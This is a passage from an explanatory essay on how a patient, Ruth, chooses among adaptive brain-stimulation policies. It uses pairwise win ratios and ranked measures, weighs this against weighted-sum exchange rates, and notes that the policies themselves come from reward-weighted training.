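| | Calm: 10%, comfort 9 | Calm: 16%, comfort 8 | Calm: 28%, comfort 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady: 6%, comfort 7** | Calm, on comfort | Steady, on tremor | Steady, on tremor |
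| **Steady: 10%, comfort 8** | Calm, on comfort | Steady, on tremor | Steady, on tremor |
| **Steady: 14%, comfort 6** | Calm, on comfort | Calm, on comfort | Steady, on tremor |

The steady policy wins five comparisons and loses four, for a win ratio of 1.25. It wins all nine comparisons with the plain policy. But the lively policy wins all 27 of its comparisons with the other three, so the limit has to be applied before this method too.

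Ranking the measures may be easier for Ruth than giving them percentages, but the ranking affects the result just as much. If she puts comfort first, the steady policy wins only three of nine comparisons and its win ratio falls to 0.5. The margin matters too. If she ignores tremor differences of less than 12 points instead of 5, the ratio is 0.8 and the calm policy wins. As with Condorcet's pairwise comparisons, the size of each win doesn't affect the ratio.

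### Is there still an exchange rate?

Someone who favours weighted sums could object that these approaches still trade one outcome against another. If Ruth picks the steady policy over the calm one, she gives up one point of comfort for 8 percentage points less tremor and slightly faster grasping. Her choice implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down might be better, since people who make such trades case by case can easily contradict themselves.

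The objection is correct that the choice implies a rate. In Ruth's case, the choice also agrees with the weights she gave when her clinician asked about specific changes. Under those weights, one comfort point is worth exactly 8 percentage points of tremor, so the differences in comfort and tremor cancel, and the steady policy scores 2 points out of 100 higher because of its faster grasp.

But she has to decide much less this way. Choosing the steady policy only shows that she values a point of comfort no more than the improvement in movement she would get for it. She doesn't need a rate that also holds when her tremor is severe, and nobody has to work out how many grasps per second would make up for emptying her savings account. She can also see what she is giving up, whereas a patient whose clinic uses a 50/25/25 score may never know that a trade was made. Her neighbour could have the same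 four results and choose the calm policy, and neither of them would be wrong.

Ruth can also change her mind. If after a month she keeps having to repeat herself on the phone, she can go back to the calm policy, as one of Busch and colleagues' patients went back to continuous stimulation despite better ratings. The team doesn't have to recalculate old scores or retrain anything. The written formula is still a useful check. If her choices keep contradicting the weights she gave, she and her clinician should find out why.

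The reply works only once there are finished policies to choose from. The software that produced Ruth's four policies still had to optimise a training reward that weighted the outcomes against each other. If those weights were badly wrong, all four policies might be poor and her choice would be worth little. A team can reduce this risk by training policies under several quite different sets of weights, so that the weights affect which policies she is offered but she makes the final decision. Trying each policy takes time, though. Busch and colleagues' patients needed nearly eight programming visits on average to settle a single adaptive setting, and one of the eight patients decided it wasn't worth the trouble.
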